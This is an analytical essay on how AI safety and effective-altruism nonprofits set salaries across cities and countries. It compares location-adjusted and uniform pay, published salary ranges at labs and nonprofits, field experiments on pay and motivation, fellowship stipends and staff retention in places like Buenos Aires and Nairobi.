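Even after a cut of £19,100, an associate who spends the whole salary in Nairobi would be much better off than in London. Commitments in Britain can reverse this. Salary Converter puts tax and other deductions at 26.6% in London and 33.4% in Nairobi, which would leave the associate about £35,200 in London and £19,200 in Nairobi. If £12,000 a year then goes on a British loan and support for a parent, £23,200 is left in London and £7,200 in Nairobi. Depending on the index used, the £7,200 buys what £26,000 would in London (*c* = 0.28), which makes the associate slightly better off in Nairobi, or only what £18,500 would (*c* = 0.39), which makes them clearly worse off.

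AIM's policy handles this case better, because the employee would propose a new figure that included the loan. Under a fixed calculator, an employer could soften the change by phasing it in over a year. If the employer kept the old salary in place permanently, the newcomer would earn the equivalent of nearly $65,000, while a Kenyan colleague hired in Nairobi for the same job would earn $39,000.

Suppose the employer asks the associate to spend two years in Nairobi setting up a programme. Applying the calculator would cut their pay by 40%, even though the employer requested the move. They may still be paying for a flat in London, their partner may have to give up a job, and they will probably shop more like an expatriate than a resident. One participant in the online discussion suggested full adjustment whenever the employer chooses the location. This works for a transfer to San Francisco,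 but in Nairobi it would reduce the salary to £13,400.

A better rule for staff who are sent is that their pay can go up but not down. The employer keeps paying the London salary and covers the extra costs of the posting, such as flights home and temporary housing. The pay gap with the Kenyan colleague remains, but it is justified by the posting and ends with it. If the associate chooses to stay after the two years, the employer can apply the ordinary calculator from then on.

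Sometimes an employee has to move even though neither they nor their employer wants it. For example, a researcher whose British visa expires may have to go home to Nairobi while the employer applies for another visa. A pay formula based only on location would treat this researcher the same as someone who chose to move, so the contract should say how long the old salary continues.

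## Paying the same everywhere

Under uniform pay, an employer offers the same salary for the same role and experience wherever the person lives. The employer does not need a price index or a survey of local wages, but has to choose one pay level that will attract people in San Francisco without paying far more than necessary in Bangalore.

### Two formulas without a location

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that works on animal welfare, global health and AI, is fully remote and lists staff in 15 countries. It sets every salary with one formula, based on title and experience, and does not negotiate. Its guide to research titles gives typical pay of $69,000 to $78,000 for someone with less than two years of relevant research, and $82,500 to $100,500 for someone with two to four years or an advanced degree. Senior researchers, who usually have five to nine years of experience, get $114,000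 to $118,000.

Rethink Priorities' recent advertisements suggest that it pays the same regardless of location, though it doesn't say so outright. Its *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Technical Focus)* job offered $75,900 to $125,400 in mid-2026 for experiments on how language models make decisions, and its *Researcher AI x Animals* job offered $80,000 to $135,000. Both jobs were remote and open to people in many countries, and both advertisements tied the exact salary to experience and title alone. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a similar think tank, uses almost the same wording about a "salary algorithm" in its *Researchers / Senior Researchers* advertisement, but lists location as one of the inputs. Rethink Priorities would presumably have listed location too if it affected salaries.

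Where someone lives can still affect their pay through the exchange rate. Rethink Priorities' *Head of Communications and Development* gives a salary in dollars and converts it to other currencies at a five-year rolling average, which lags further behind the current rate than Epoch AI's one-year average. If a dollar averaged 600 pesos in the first year, then 700, 800, 900 and 1,000 in the next four, an $80,000 salary would be converted at 800 pesos to the dollar and be worth only $64,000 at the latest rate. The longer average protects staff and budgets from sudden swings, but it would work badly in a country like Argentina unless the employer made an exception.

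Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, gave more detailed reasons when it introduced its first pay formula. Until then, the executive director had set salaries, partly by negotiation. The charity considered seven factors and kept two. The level of the post accounted for 90 to 100% of pay, and years of service for the rest. It dropped living costs because its staff could work from anywhere, so it saw living in an expensive city as a personal spending choice, like a large house or frequent travel. It also thought location-based pay would be hard to budget for, and didn't want to cut someone's salary drastically because they had moved.

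The charity conceded that adjusting for location might have helped it hire and keep people in expensive cities and made its money go further. Its argument about personal choice is a good reason not to pay extra for San Francisco, but it gives a donor less reason to pay a San Francisco salary in Nairobi, where lower pay might attract the same person.

The policy still seems to be in place. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Researcher* (2026) offers a single salary of $72,358 to applicants anywhere in the world. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Senior Growth Specialist* (2026) offers $43.39 to $54.24 an hour, also worldwide, for a part-time post reporting to a director in India. Neither advertisement mentions an adjustment for location. The hourly range suggests that the formula now includes something besides level and years of service, since a new employee has none.

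An employer with a single pay scale still has to decide how to handle pension rules and inflation that differ between countries. British law requires employers to pay into staff pensions, so Animal Charity Evaluators reduced its British salaries by the extra amount it contributed. The charity also raised everyone's pay each year by American inflation, which it expected to be 1 to 3%. A raise of that size would have covered little of the increase in living costs for an employee in Buenos Aires in 2024, when local prices rose by about 70% in dollars.

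The same problem arises with health care. The Engine Room, a nonprofit that works on technology and human rights, had staff in ten countries. Some had free national health care, while others paid for their own. *Rethinking compensation for a global remote team*, by Abayed and Williams, reports that equal salaries alone would have left that difference in place, so the organisation also arranged or reimbursed health cover for people without it. It had previously set pay with a location-based calculator, but staff moved often during the pandemic, and some moves raised their pay while others cut it. In late 2022, it stopped adjusting pay for location and based salaries on American standards.

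The Engine Room accepted that staff in poorer countries would now have more buying power than many colleagues in richer ones. To fund the new pay and benefits, it reduced paid leave, ended its sabbaticals and cut some smaller stipends. Abayed and Williams report that staff strongly supported the new security, but don't say whether the change affected recruitment or turnover.

### Worldwide pay ranges in AI safety

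Several AI safety employers publish one salary range for the whole world and vary pay within it. FAR.AI offers $150,000 to $250,000 "depending on experience and location" for its *Senior Research Engineer* role, a technical safety job that can be done from Berkeley or from most countries outside the US. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Investigator* role was open to people "Anywhere in the World" in 2025, at $90,000 to $150,000 depending on experience and geography. Epoch AI pays senior researchers $168,000 to $300,000, depending partly on location.

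Two employers pay more in certain cities because they think staff are more useful there. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy offers higher salaries in Washington, San Francisco and London, where staff can meet officials and companies in person. Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to AI alignment, adds 25% for working at its bases in Berkeley, London or Melbourne. Its salary range is 80,000 to 200,000, presumably in dollars, and the maximum includes the bonus, so the best-paid person would get 160,000 elsewhere before any other location adjustment. Someone who favors uniform pay could accept such a bonus for staff who meet officials every week, since their job is somewhat different, but it would be harder to justify for an accountant.

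Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, varies pay by country, up to a cap. Its *Senior AI Researcher* listing offers the market rate in the country where the person has permission to work, but never more than the rate in Portugal. An American and a Portuguese researcher would therefore have the same maximum, while an Indian researcher would presumably get less.

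Of these employers, only Rethink Priorities appears to pay the same everywhere, and AI is just one of its areas.

### What uniform pay costs a team of ten

The table covers a hypothetical team of ten equally experienced engineers, with two in San Francisco, four in Prague and four in Bangalore. It uses the salaries from the earlier comparison of one job in three cities. Only the Czech figure is real. The table leaves out employer taxes and other costs.

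| City | Staff | Local-market pay, each | Uniform pay at $100,000, each | Uniform pay at the San Francisco rate, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Prague | 4 | $67,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Bangalore | 4 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | 10 | $868,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Paying everyone the San Francisco rate costs 2.3 times as much as paying local-market rates, so the employer could hire only four people with $868,000. A uniform salary of $100,000, close to the top of the middle band in Rethink Priorities' guide, would cost 15% more than local-market pay, but only because the engineers in San Francisco would earn half of what they could get from other employers.

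If both of them turn the job down and the employer hires two more people in Prague, the uniform bill is still $1 million. The local-market bill would fall to $602,000, so uniform pay would now cost 66% more. A charity that pays everyone a middling salary may therefore end up with few people in expensive cities and save no money as a result. But its managers have no financial reason to choose a mediocre candidate in Bangalore over a better one in Prague.

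The same salary also buys much more in some cities than in others. In San Francisco, $100,000 buys what about $83,000 would at average American prices. In Prague it buys what about $161,000 would, and in Bangalore what between $345,000 and $476,000 would, depending on the estimate of Indian prices.

Uniform pay also makes raises more expensive. If the two engineers in San Francisco will stay only for $120,000, an employer that pays local market rates can give them $20,000 each, for $40,000 in total. An employer committed to uniform pay has to raise all ten salaries, which costs $200,000, and $160,000 of that goes to people who weren't about to leave.

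### When headquarters sets foreign wages

Some large companies have a milder version of this problem. In a 2020 working paper, *Across-Country Wage Compression in Multinationals*, the economists Jonas Hjort, Xuan Li and Heather Sarsons found that many multinationals link pay at their foreign sites to pay at headquarters. To rule out that such firms simply hire better workers everywhere, the economists looked at changes in headquarters wages caused by events at home, such as a higher minimum wage or a shift in the exchange rate. Companies that linked their wages passed some of the change on to workers abroad, even though those workers' own labour markets had not changed.

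The higher wages seem to have reduced some hiring abroad, particularly of low-skilled workers, as one would expect if a company has to pay more for the same work. A charity on a fixed grant has even less room than a company to absorb higher wages, because it can't raise its prices. If it tied salaries in Nairobi to those in San Francisco, competition for engineers in California could reduce the number of people it employed in Kenya.

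This evidence applies only partly to AI safety organisations. A multinational can replace a cleaner or a clerk abroad with a contractor, but a safety organisation that needs one particular researcher may pay the higher salary and cut something else. Most of these companies also link foreign pay to headquarters pay without making the two equal, so their experience probably understates how much paying the same everywhere would affect a budget.

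### Paying for the value of the work

In an online post, a member of the effective altruism movement in Kenya argued that charities should pay African staff more, basing salaries on the value of their work instead of where they live. If a researcher in Nairobi produces the same report as one in New York, the report is worth the same to the charity. The post also suggested that well-paid African staff could use the extra income to support effective charities or fund local entrepreneurs.

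A critic who lives in Uganda doubted that staff would give away much of the money. The critic wrote that jobs at charities and aid organisations are already among the best paid in the country, and that some people pay bribes to get them. These jobs attract everyone who wants a good salary, whether or not they care about the work. The author replied that employers could encourage staff to donate, perhaps 10% of the extra income.

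The donation argument looks weak even if staff are generous. Suppose a charity could fill a post for $20,000 but pays $60,000, and the employee gives away half of it. The charity has spent an extra $40,000 to produce $30,000 in donations, when it could have donated the whole $40,000 itself. The higher salary makes sense on these grounds only if the employee knows much better than the charity where money is needed, or if the salary also buys better work.

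The critic suggested hiring three people at $20,000 instead of one at $60,000. This comparison makes the cheaper option look better than it is, because it counts only salaries. If each person also needs $30,000 worth of mentoring, as in the earlier example, each costs $50,000 at the lower salary and $90,000 at the higher one. For $90,000, the charity then gets 1.8 people at the lower salary instead of three. It still gets more for its money if they are equally good, but a salary of $60,000 may attract someone who needs less mentoring.

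The critic also pointed out that a salary of $40,000 might leave nothing to spare in New York but $30,000 in Nairobi. Both sides acknowledged that relatives often have a claim on some of this surplus. In many African families, people with good jobs pay school fees and medical bills for relatives who don't have them, a duty sometimes called "black tax". The post's author had attended conferences abroad thanks to such help. Another participant had heard from Kenyan entrepreneurs that this duty pushed them towards safer careers. A cost-of-living index doesn't include these payments, so it overstates how much an employee in Nairobi can keep.

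Paying by value has another problem, which applies in any country. *Jobs at EA organizations are overpaid here is why* argues that it leads charities to bid against one another. Suppose a researcher would earn $60,000 in an ordinary job, and two charities each value the researcher's work at $300,000. Either charity gains by outbidding the other at any salary below $300,000. If the bidding reaches $280,000, the winning charity gets the same work it would have got for $60,000 and has $220,000 less for everything else. The argument assumes that the researcher would have worked for a charity anyway, but a higher salary that draws someone out of an unrelated job adds a person to the field.

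Value is also hard to measure. Nobody can say what a paper on deceptive models is worth, so an employer that wants to pay by value usually has to base salaries on what a hub employer pays for similar work. Those salaries partly reflect rents in California.

### Whom higher pay attracts

Many people in effective altruism share the critic's worry about motivation. In a 2017 survey of the movement's leaders, quoted in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, one respondent thought higher salaries would do little to attract top talent, since the best candidates were also the most altruistic. The article argues that people confuse willingness to accept low pay with fitness for the job. Two equally committed people may need very different salaries because one has children or is further into a career. Others have added that someone can be generous enough to take a pay cut but care little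 about which work does the most good.

Economists have tested the worry in field experiments, though none involved AI safety or research jobs. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, is the closest test of salary itself. It studied a Mexican government programme hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The researchers randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos. Applicants took intelligence and personality tests and answered questions about their motivation for public service.

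The higher salary attracted applicants who were more able and had earned more in their previous jobs, and the economists found no sign that they were less motivated. People offered the higher salary were about 15 percentage points more likely to accept the job. The study did not measure how well recruits later performed.

Erika Deserranno's 2019 paper, *Financial Incentives as Signals*, describes an experiment in Uganda with BRAC, a large development organisation that was recruiting health promoters in 315 villages. The promoters would visit households, give advice and earn money by selling health products. The job was new, so candidates had little idea what it paid. Deserranno varied whether they heard about the low end, the middle or the high end of the likely earnings, but the actual terms were the same for everyone.

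Villages that heard the higher figures had more applicants and filled more vacancies. But candidates there thought the job did less for the community, and the most socially motivated people were less likely to apply. Socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better.

Evidence from Zambia suggests that careful selection can solve much of this problem. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee worked with the government as it recruited community health workers across 48 districts. The recruitment posters emphasised career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. Everyone hired had the same job, pay and prospects.

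The career posters attracted some less altruistic applicants, but mainly among the less able. The selection panels hired the strongest applicants, who were just as altruistic as the strongest applicants in the other districts. These hires made 29% more household visits than those in the other districts, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25% relative to the other districts. The experiment varied the career prospects advertised on the posters but not the salary, so it is only indirect evidence about pay.

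Results in Uganda may have differed from those in the other two countries because of what applicants already knew about the job and how strictly employers chose among them. As with BRAC's job in Uganda, few people in Nairobi know what AI safety work involves, so applicants to a safety group there may learn more from a very high salary than from anything else in the advertisement. But the group can usually choose from many applicants and test them, as the Zambian government could. A work trial and a clear account of what the job is for would probably be better than a low salary for finding committed people.

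Habryka's worry about poorly supervised grantees still applies. Funders can't measure research as easily as a health service can count household visits, so people who apply mainly for the money could do more damage than in the experiments. This risk is higher with a stipend and no manager than with a salary in a team.

None of these experiments tested an increase nearly as large as those uniform pay can produce. The higher salary in Mexico was a third above the lower one. The $72,358 that Animal Charity Evaluators offers a researcher is 26 times Kenya's yearly output per person. Skilled Kenyans earn far more than that average, but such a salary could still be several times their other offers. The Mexican result supports paying well above the minimum that would fill a post, but it is weak evidence about paying five times as much.

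### Who loses the person hired

The critic in Uganda also worried that a salary of $70,000 there would attract the best candidates in the country, including people who might otherwise run a local government or a business with many employees. Few jobs in Kampala pay that much, whereas a New York charity offering the same salary competes with thousands of better-paid jobs. The post's author replied that African professionals should have the same chance as anyone else to compete for important jobs, and that plenty of capable people would remain.

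Deserranno, Aisha Nansamba and Nancy Qian found that this kind of loss did occur when an aid organisation began recruiting health workers in Ugandan villages. Where a village already had a government health worker, the organisation often hired that same person, who then had less time for the government role. These villages ended up with less health care in total, and infant mortality rose. In villages without a government worker, the organisation's worker improved care and infant mortality fell.

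Even modest pay could have caused this, because government health workers in the villages earned little or nothing. The harm came from hiring the one person who already provided the service. A safety organisation could do the same to a university by hiring its only machine learning lecturer. The consequences would be slower and less grave than a rise in infant deaths, but the students who would have learned from that lecturer are also the people a local safety group hopes to recruit. The risk is much smaller in Bangalore, which has many engineers and where a new employer would more often hire from a multinational than from a university.

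Local safety groups can lose people in the same way. Rethink Priorities' 2026 rate for an entry-level researcher is $75,900, just over twice the $36,000 a year that BAISH proposed for its senior staff in Buenos Aires. If a remote employer with uniform pay hired one of BAISH's directors, the field would gain a researcher but might lose most of a community that took years to build.

Employers can limit the damage by hiring people part-time. Timaeus is starting a fellowship for tenured academics and other senior researchers who want to contribute to its work while keeping their posts. In a city with only a few such researchers, a similar arrangement would let a safety organisation pay well for someone's research without taking them away from their students.

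## Pay gaps with the leading labs, and who stays

A safety group in Buenos Aires or Nairobi can lose people to remote nonprofits or to the leading labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic's 2026 San Francisco listing for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year plus shares. The midpoint is almost 12 times the $36,000 a year that BAISH proposed for its senior staff.

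This ratio mixes two gaps, because the employers are of different kinds and in different cities. Putting a hub nonprofit between them separates the two:

lab in hub ÷ group elsewhere = (lab in hub ÷ nonprofit in hub) × (nonprofit in hub ÷ group elsewhere)

If the nonprofit is FAR.AI, where the midpoint of the salary range for a senior research engineer is $200,000, the first factor is 2.1 and the second is 5.6. Donors can shrink the second factor by paying more in Buenos Aires. They have less control over the first, which grows whenever the labs raise salaries and hub nonprofits don't follow.

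### Labs and nonprofits in the same city

METR, which studies whether AI models could threaten humanity, comes closest of any nonprofit to lab pay in the Bay Area. On its *Careers* page, METR promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs". The table compares the pay in its job feed, METR (2026), with Anthropic's and with three other lab listings for safety researchers: OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026).

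| Employer and work | Base salary | On top |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment | $350,000–500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, misalignment | $295,000–445,000 | Equity |
| Google DeepMind, alignment | $174,000–253,000 | Equity and a 15% target bonus |
| METR, research | $285,548–503,116 | No equity |
| FAR.AI, senior research engineer | $150,000–250,000 | No equity |

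METR's minimum salary is higher than Google DeepMind's maximum base salary. The full target bonus would bring Google DeepMind's maximum to about $291,000, barely above METR's minimum. But Google DeepMind asks for only three years' experience, so its post may be more junior.

The biggest difference between the labs and METR is equity (shares in the company), which a nonprofit cannot give. None of the listings shows how large the share grants are. If Anthropic gave a researcher shares worth $300,000 a year, for example, the gap between the midpoints of its range and METR's would rise from 8% to 84%.

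The labs also recruit from outside the field. OpenAI welcomes people who have never worked on safety for its agent safety post, yet the minimum salary is $85,000 higher than for its misalignment post, which calls for at least four years in red-teaming or a similar specialism. The agent safety listing is three months newer, so the difference may be due to OpenAI raising its pay over the summer. Either way, a strong machine learning engineer can qualify for lab pay without first spending a few years at a small safety group.

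METR has raised its pay quickly. In 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. The minimum is now 59% higher and the maximum 20% higher, though the comparison is rough because METR has since merged its research jobs into one listing. By keeping up with the labs, METR has widened the pay gap between itself and groups in lower-cost places. A salary of $36,000 in Buenos Aires is about an eighth of the midpoint of METR's 2024 range and about an eleventh of the midpoint of its 2026 range.

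The gap looks wider in London. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, offered £100,000 to £200,000 in its *Research Scientist / Engineer* listing, which has since expired. By mid-2026 Anthropic was offering £260,000 to £370,000 for alignment research in the city, about 2.1 times as much at the midpoints. Some of that gap may be due to the age of Apollo's listing. GovAI's 2025 range for research fellows was lower still, at £80,000 to £100,000, but its fellows study governance and fewer of them could get a lab's engineering salary.

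### The same kind of employer in another city

Anthropic now seems to pay alignment researchers about the same in London and San Francisco. In January 2026, it offered £250,000 to £270,000 in London. By June, the range for its London *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role was £260,000 to £370,000. At $1.35 to the pound, that is $351,000 to $499,500, almost exactly the San Francisco range.

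If both cities are 20% more expensive than their national averages, the salary in the middle of the range buys as much in London as $398,000 would at average American prices, and as much in San Francisco as $354,000 would. But the London job is harder to get. Anthropic is concentrating on its San Francisco teams and warns London applicants that they may not hear back unless they are an unusually strong fit.

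Nonprofit pay varies much more from city to city, and it's harder to find two nonprofits hiring for the same work. BAISH's proposed community lead, for example, would scout for talent, run events and build links with other organisations, so an alignment researcher is a poor comparison. FAR.AI's Senior Communications Manager role, which pays $125,000 to $175,000 depending on experience and location, is somewhat closer.

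The table uses the midpoint of each range. Its purchasing power figures use the 2026 price level ratios and the same assumed 20% for San Francisco and London.

| Comparison | Pay | Ratio at market exchange rates | Ratio in purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area: Anthropic and METR | $425,000 and $394,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bay Area: Anthropic and FAR.AI | $425,000 and $200,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
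| London: Anthropic and Apollo Research | £315,000 and £150,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic: San Francisco and London | $425,000 and £315,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| METR in Berkeley and Apollo Research in London | $394,000 and £150,000 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| FAR.AI communications in Berkeley and BAISH senior post | $150,000 and $36,000 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic in San Francisco and BAISH senior post | $425,000 and $36,000 | 11.8 | 4.8 |

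For an organiser who plans to spend the whole salary where they live, a job in Berkeley would therefore mean a pay rise of about 70% before tax. Many people would turn that down to stay near their families. A researcher with an offer from Anthropic would have to give up far more to stay.

Comparing salaries by purchasing power understates the appeal of San Francisco pay to anyone who plans to save and go home. An Argentine researcher who earned $425,000 there, paid about 40% in tax and lived on $100,000 would save $155,000 a year. Two years of savings would come to $310,000, more than eight years of senior pay at BAISH.

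Some employers offer higher pay without requiring a move. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* listing offered $80,000 to $175,000 and was open to people anywhere in the world, including those applying for their first research post. Its minimum is more than twice what BAISH proposed. The communications job is also open to remote staff, but only in time zones compatible with the United States. Buenos Aires is an hour or two ahead of New York, so people there could apply, but someone in Nairobi or Bangalore would have to work at night.

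### Lab jobs in India

All three labs advertised jobs in India in 2026, but none were in safety research. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, AQUA, DeepMind* (2026) is for a team in Bangalore that develops AI agents. The work is mainly to make the agents better at their tasks, with some collaboration with Google's responsible AI teams. Anthropic's *Startup Partnerships* is a commercial post in the same city, and OpenAI's *AI Deployment Engineer* is a post helping large customers in Delhi use the company's models.

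Google and Anthropic publish no pay for their Bangalore posts, so the gap between their Indian and American salaries is unknown. The San Francisco figures are probably public because California requires most employers to put a salary range in their job advertisements. Local prices can still be used to estimate the Indian salary that would give a researcher the same standard of living as a colleague in California. The midpoint of Google DeepMind's American range, $213,500, buys as much in San Francisco as about $178,000 would at average American prices. A salary of $37,000 to $52,000 would buy as much in Bangalore, depending on the estimate of Indian prices.

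Google may well pay a researcher with a doctorate and a publication record more than that, because companies in Bangalore compete for experienced engineers. If so, the researcher has little financial reason to emigrate. A local safety group would still struggle to match the offer, and a researcher who left it for Google would work on agents instead of safety.

### Fellowship stipends per full-time month

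Many people enter the field through a fellowship, so a stipend is often the first pay they compare. Programmes differ in length and hours, but their stipends can all be converted to pay per month of full-time work.

AE Studio, a technology company, helps run a remote alignment fellowship that pays $12,000 for eight full-time weeks, or $6,500 a month. The Buenos Aires and Cape Town stipends are much lower, though the Cape Town fellowship covered flights from anywhere in the world. The University of Cape Town's *Cooperative Research AI Fellowship* (2025) invited people at any career stage, from outstanding undergraduates to professors, to apply for 12 places.

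ILINA Program, in Nairobi, asked donors on Manifund for enough to pay each junior research fellow $12,000, plus travel, so that its stipends would be competitive with those of similar fellowships. The request doesn't include what fellows received before or how long the fellowship lasts, so the table gives the monthly rate for three possible lengths, assuming full-time work.

| Programme | Terms | Per full-time month | What that buys, at average US prices |
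|---|---|---|---|
| AISAR, Buenos Aires | $600 a month for 20 hours a week, six months | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| ILINA, Nairobi (proposed) | $12,000 in total | $4,000 over three months, $2,000 over six or $1,000 over twelve | $11,400, $5,700 or $2,900 |
| Cape Town | $3,000 a month for three months, plus housing and flights | $3,000 | $6,700, plus housing |
| AE Studio, remote | $12,000 for eight weeks | $6,500 | $5,400 in San Francisco, $13,300 in Buenos Aires |
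| Open Philanthropy, US university organisers | Former full-time baseline | $5,500–7,000 | $5,500–7,000 |

AISAR's rate is low even for Buenos Aires. Scaled to full-time hours, it would be below the $1,500 a month that one researcher there budgeted to live frugally between jobs. But AISAR's scholars are advanced students who spend half the week on AISAR work, which leaves time for other paid work.

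A low stipend also makes room for more scholars. AISAR had six in its first edition, in the second half of 2025, and BAISH expects 15 in the next. At $600 a month for six months, 15 stipends cost $54,000. If AISAR paid half of Cape Town's monthly rate for its half-time work, or $1,500, the same money would support only six scholars. The larger group makes sense if the aim is to find out who has talent for research, since some will drop out anyway. A higher stipend would do more for students who have to earn a living, many of whom cannot afford to apply at $600.

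AE Studio's remote fellowship pays more for eight weeks than AISAR pays for three semesters, but it hardly competes with AISAR. AE Studio offered six places worldwide and looked for applicants with a strong background in machine learning. A student could do AISAR first, then apply for the fellowship.

### Leaving an employer, the country or the field

People who worry about retention often differ on whether they mean losing someone from a local group, a country or the field. If an organiser in Buenos Aires takes a remote job with 80,000 Hours, they leave the local group but stay in Argentina and in AI safety. If they join Anthropic's alignment team in San Francisco, they leave Argentina but stay in AI safety. An engineer who quits a safety group in Bangalore for Google DeepMind's agents team stays in India but leaves AI safety.

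Safety jobs at the labs usually mean leaving the country, because the labs expect staff to work in their offices. OpenAI expects three days a week in the office, and Anthropic expects at least a quarter of the time. METR's technical staff come in three to five days a week. For someone who wants to stay in Buenos Aires, lab salaries are mostly irrelevant, and the offers that compete with BAISH's come from remote nonprofits. 80,000 Hours' range for a remote recruiting post is equivalent to about $91,000 to $118,000, or two and a half to just over three times BAISH's senior pay.

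BAISH has published the best record of where a local group's members went. It says it helped at least five members, including directors, into full-time AI safety jobs at organisations such as Apart Research, 80,000 Hours and Equistamp, which evaluates AI models. It also counts 20 members who entered fellowships and training programmes run by others. Eight went to ML4Good's training camps, the most of any programme, and four each joined the research programmes MARS and SPAR. The programme places BAISH lists add up to at least 25, so some members probably took part in more than one.

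More than 80 people have taken BAISH's courses, and five jobs would be about 6% of that. The true rate among course participants may be lower, because the directors may never have taken a course. It is also hard to tell how much BAISH contributed, because it has no comparison group and someone keen enough to join a safety group might have found the same job alone. Its record doesn't show where the five people live. Two of the three named employers hire remotely, so some of the five may still be in Buenos Aires and helping to run BAISH.

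Elsewhere in Latin America, the region's two best-known training programmes have closed. These were Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's AI safety work in 2026 took the closures as a sign of how thin the field is there, and thought that the remaining programmes mostly send people abroad because the region has no permanent institution that could employ them.

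Former participants may still work in the field elsewhere. But when a programme closes, the next class of students has nowhere to apply, and its organisers take their knowledge of local universities and funders to other jobs. Neither closure is known to have been related to pay.

### Is a move to a hub a loss?

BAISH aims to prepare people for useful posts "be it locally or abroad", so it would count a member who moves to London or San Francisco for a safety job as a success. A donor who cares only about the total amount of good safety research would agree if the person produces more in a hub. Moretti's study of inventors gives some reason to expect this.

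The answer is different if the person who leaves was training others. BAISH's five placements since 2024 come to about two a year. Suppose losing one director would reduce that to one a year. A director who moved to a hub would immediately add one researcher to the field, but the group would place one fewer person each year, so from the second year the field would have fewer people than if the director had stayed. If someone else could take over within a few months, the field would gain from the move.

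A city is therefore hurt most when its first senior people leave. BAISH names seniority as one of its two main limits, and a member who has become experienced enough for a hub job could also remove that limit. One departure would matter much less in a city with 50 experienced researchers.

Some work also has to happen in a particular place. BAISH wants to start a group to advise Argentine politicians, which its leader could hardly do from London. Testing whether an AI model's safeguards work in Portuguese or Quechua requires people who know the language well, though they could live anywhere. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built a test in English and Portuguese, which showed that how likely a model is to refuse a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets. A Brazilian researcher in Berkeley could do such a study, but would be further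 from the colleagues and students who notice these failures in daily use.

People who leave can still help the group they came from. A researcher in San Francisco who saves $155,000 a year, as in the earlier example, could pay for four senior posts at BAISH's rate. The researcher could also mentor students remotely, though remote teams seem to give junior members less say in choosing research questions. A programme can't count on the money or the mentoring, since someone who moves at 25 may have different priorities at 35.

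A programme should therefore be judged against its stated goals. A funder who wants to train people for the whole field should count jobs anywhere, while one who wants a lasting research community in Nairobi should count how many experienced people work there after a few years.

### What AIM's staff said about pay

Nobody has published a comparable record of why people leave AI safety groups in lower-cost countries. The most detailed evidence on pay and retention comes from AIM, which starts charities in other fields. When AIM surveyed its staff in April 2026, most earned around £49,000 on a London scale. In that survey, 35% said they would be at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary didn't change.

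In the survey, 47% of respondents relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88% were saving less for the long term than they wanted to. They also tended to feel uncomfortable asking for a salary that met their needs, and AIM's write-up described a subtle culture of shame about money.

AIM doesn't give the number of respondents, but it has just over 20 staff, and 17 is the only number in that range that fits the published percentages. In that case, six people might have looked for another job and eight relied on help. If one person changed their answer to either question, the result would move by about six percentage points.

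The question about leaving also measured an intention. Staff could easily say they might look for another job, and those who knew that AIM was reviewing its pay had some reason to say so. But the survey missed everyone who had already left or turned AIM down over money, so it may have understated the problem. AIM has since raised its pay, so it cannot find out what the six would have done at their old salaries.

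AIM's recruitment record is stronger evidence, because it concerns decisions people actually made. AIM lost at least three preferred candidates over a gap of about £5,000 a year, roughly 10% of the median salary. Pay is also the most common reason promising people give when they turn down AIM's approaches. Some may cite pay to avoid telling a recruiter that the work didn't interest them, but the specific figure suggests that these three had compared salaries.

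AIM is a single charity with no particular focus on lower-cost countries, so its percentages are weak evidence about staff in Buenos Aires or Nairobi, who face different rents, family duties and job offers. Its experience does suggest that even strong supporters of a cause can be sensitive to fairly small differences in pay. People can accept modest pay in principle and still find their own too low to live on. In the same survey, 94% backed basing salaries on need, yet a third were thinking about leaving.

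Low pay may also look better for retention than it is. AIM concluded that it had been selecting people who had savings, a well-paid partner or few expenses. Such people can stay for years, which keeps turnover low, while people without those advantages never apply. The same could happen at a group in Buenos Aires that relies on volunteers, and no one could tell from its turnover figures.

Raising pay at one organisation can create a shortage at another. A reader asked AIM whether paying its staff more would draw people away from starting charities of their own, which often cannot pay as much. AIM thought there was little overlap between potential staff and potential founders, but four of its staff had been through its programme for founders. The overlap is likely to be greater in a city where only a handful of people work on AI safety.

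### Short grants, few senior colleagues and visas

BAISH's budget would pay its staff for six months. Someone who takes the job has to consider the chance that it ends there. If a renewal is as likely as not, the expected pay over the first year is

$18,000 + 0.5 × $18,000 = $27,000

A permanent job at $27,000 would therefore pay as much on average, and a cautious person would prefer it because the income is certain. BAISH would have to offer $4,000 a month to match the expected income from a secure post at $36,000. A donor could achieve the same by guaranteeing a full year at $3,000 a month, which would cost $36,000 for certain instead of $27,000 on average. The $4,000 rate would also cost an expected $36,000, but for an average of only nine months' work instead of a full year.

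These figures leave out what the person could earn after the grant ends. Someone who can find another job within weeks loses little, so short grants are worst for people with specialised skills and few local employers, such as AI safety organisers in most cities outside the hubs.

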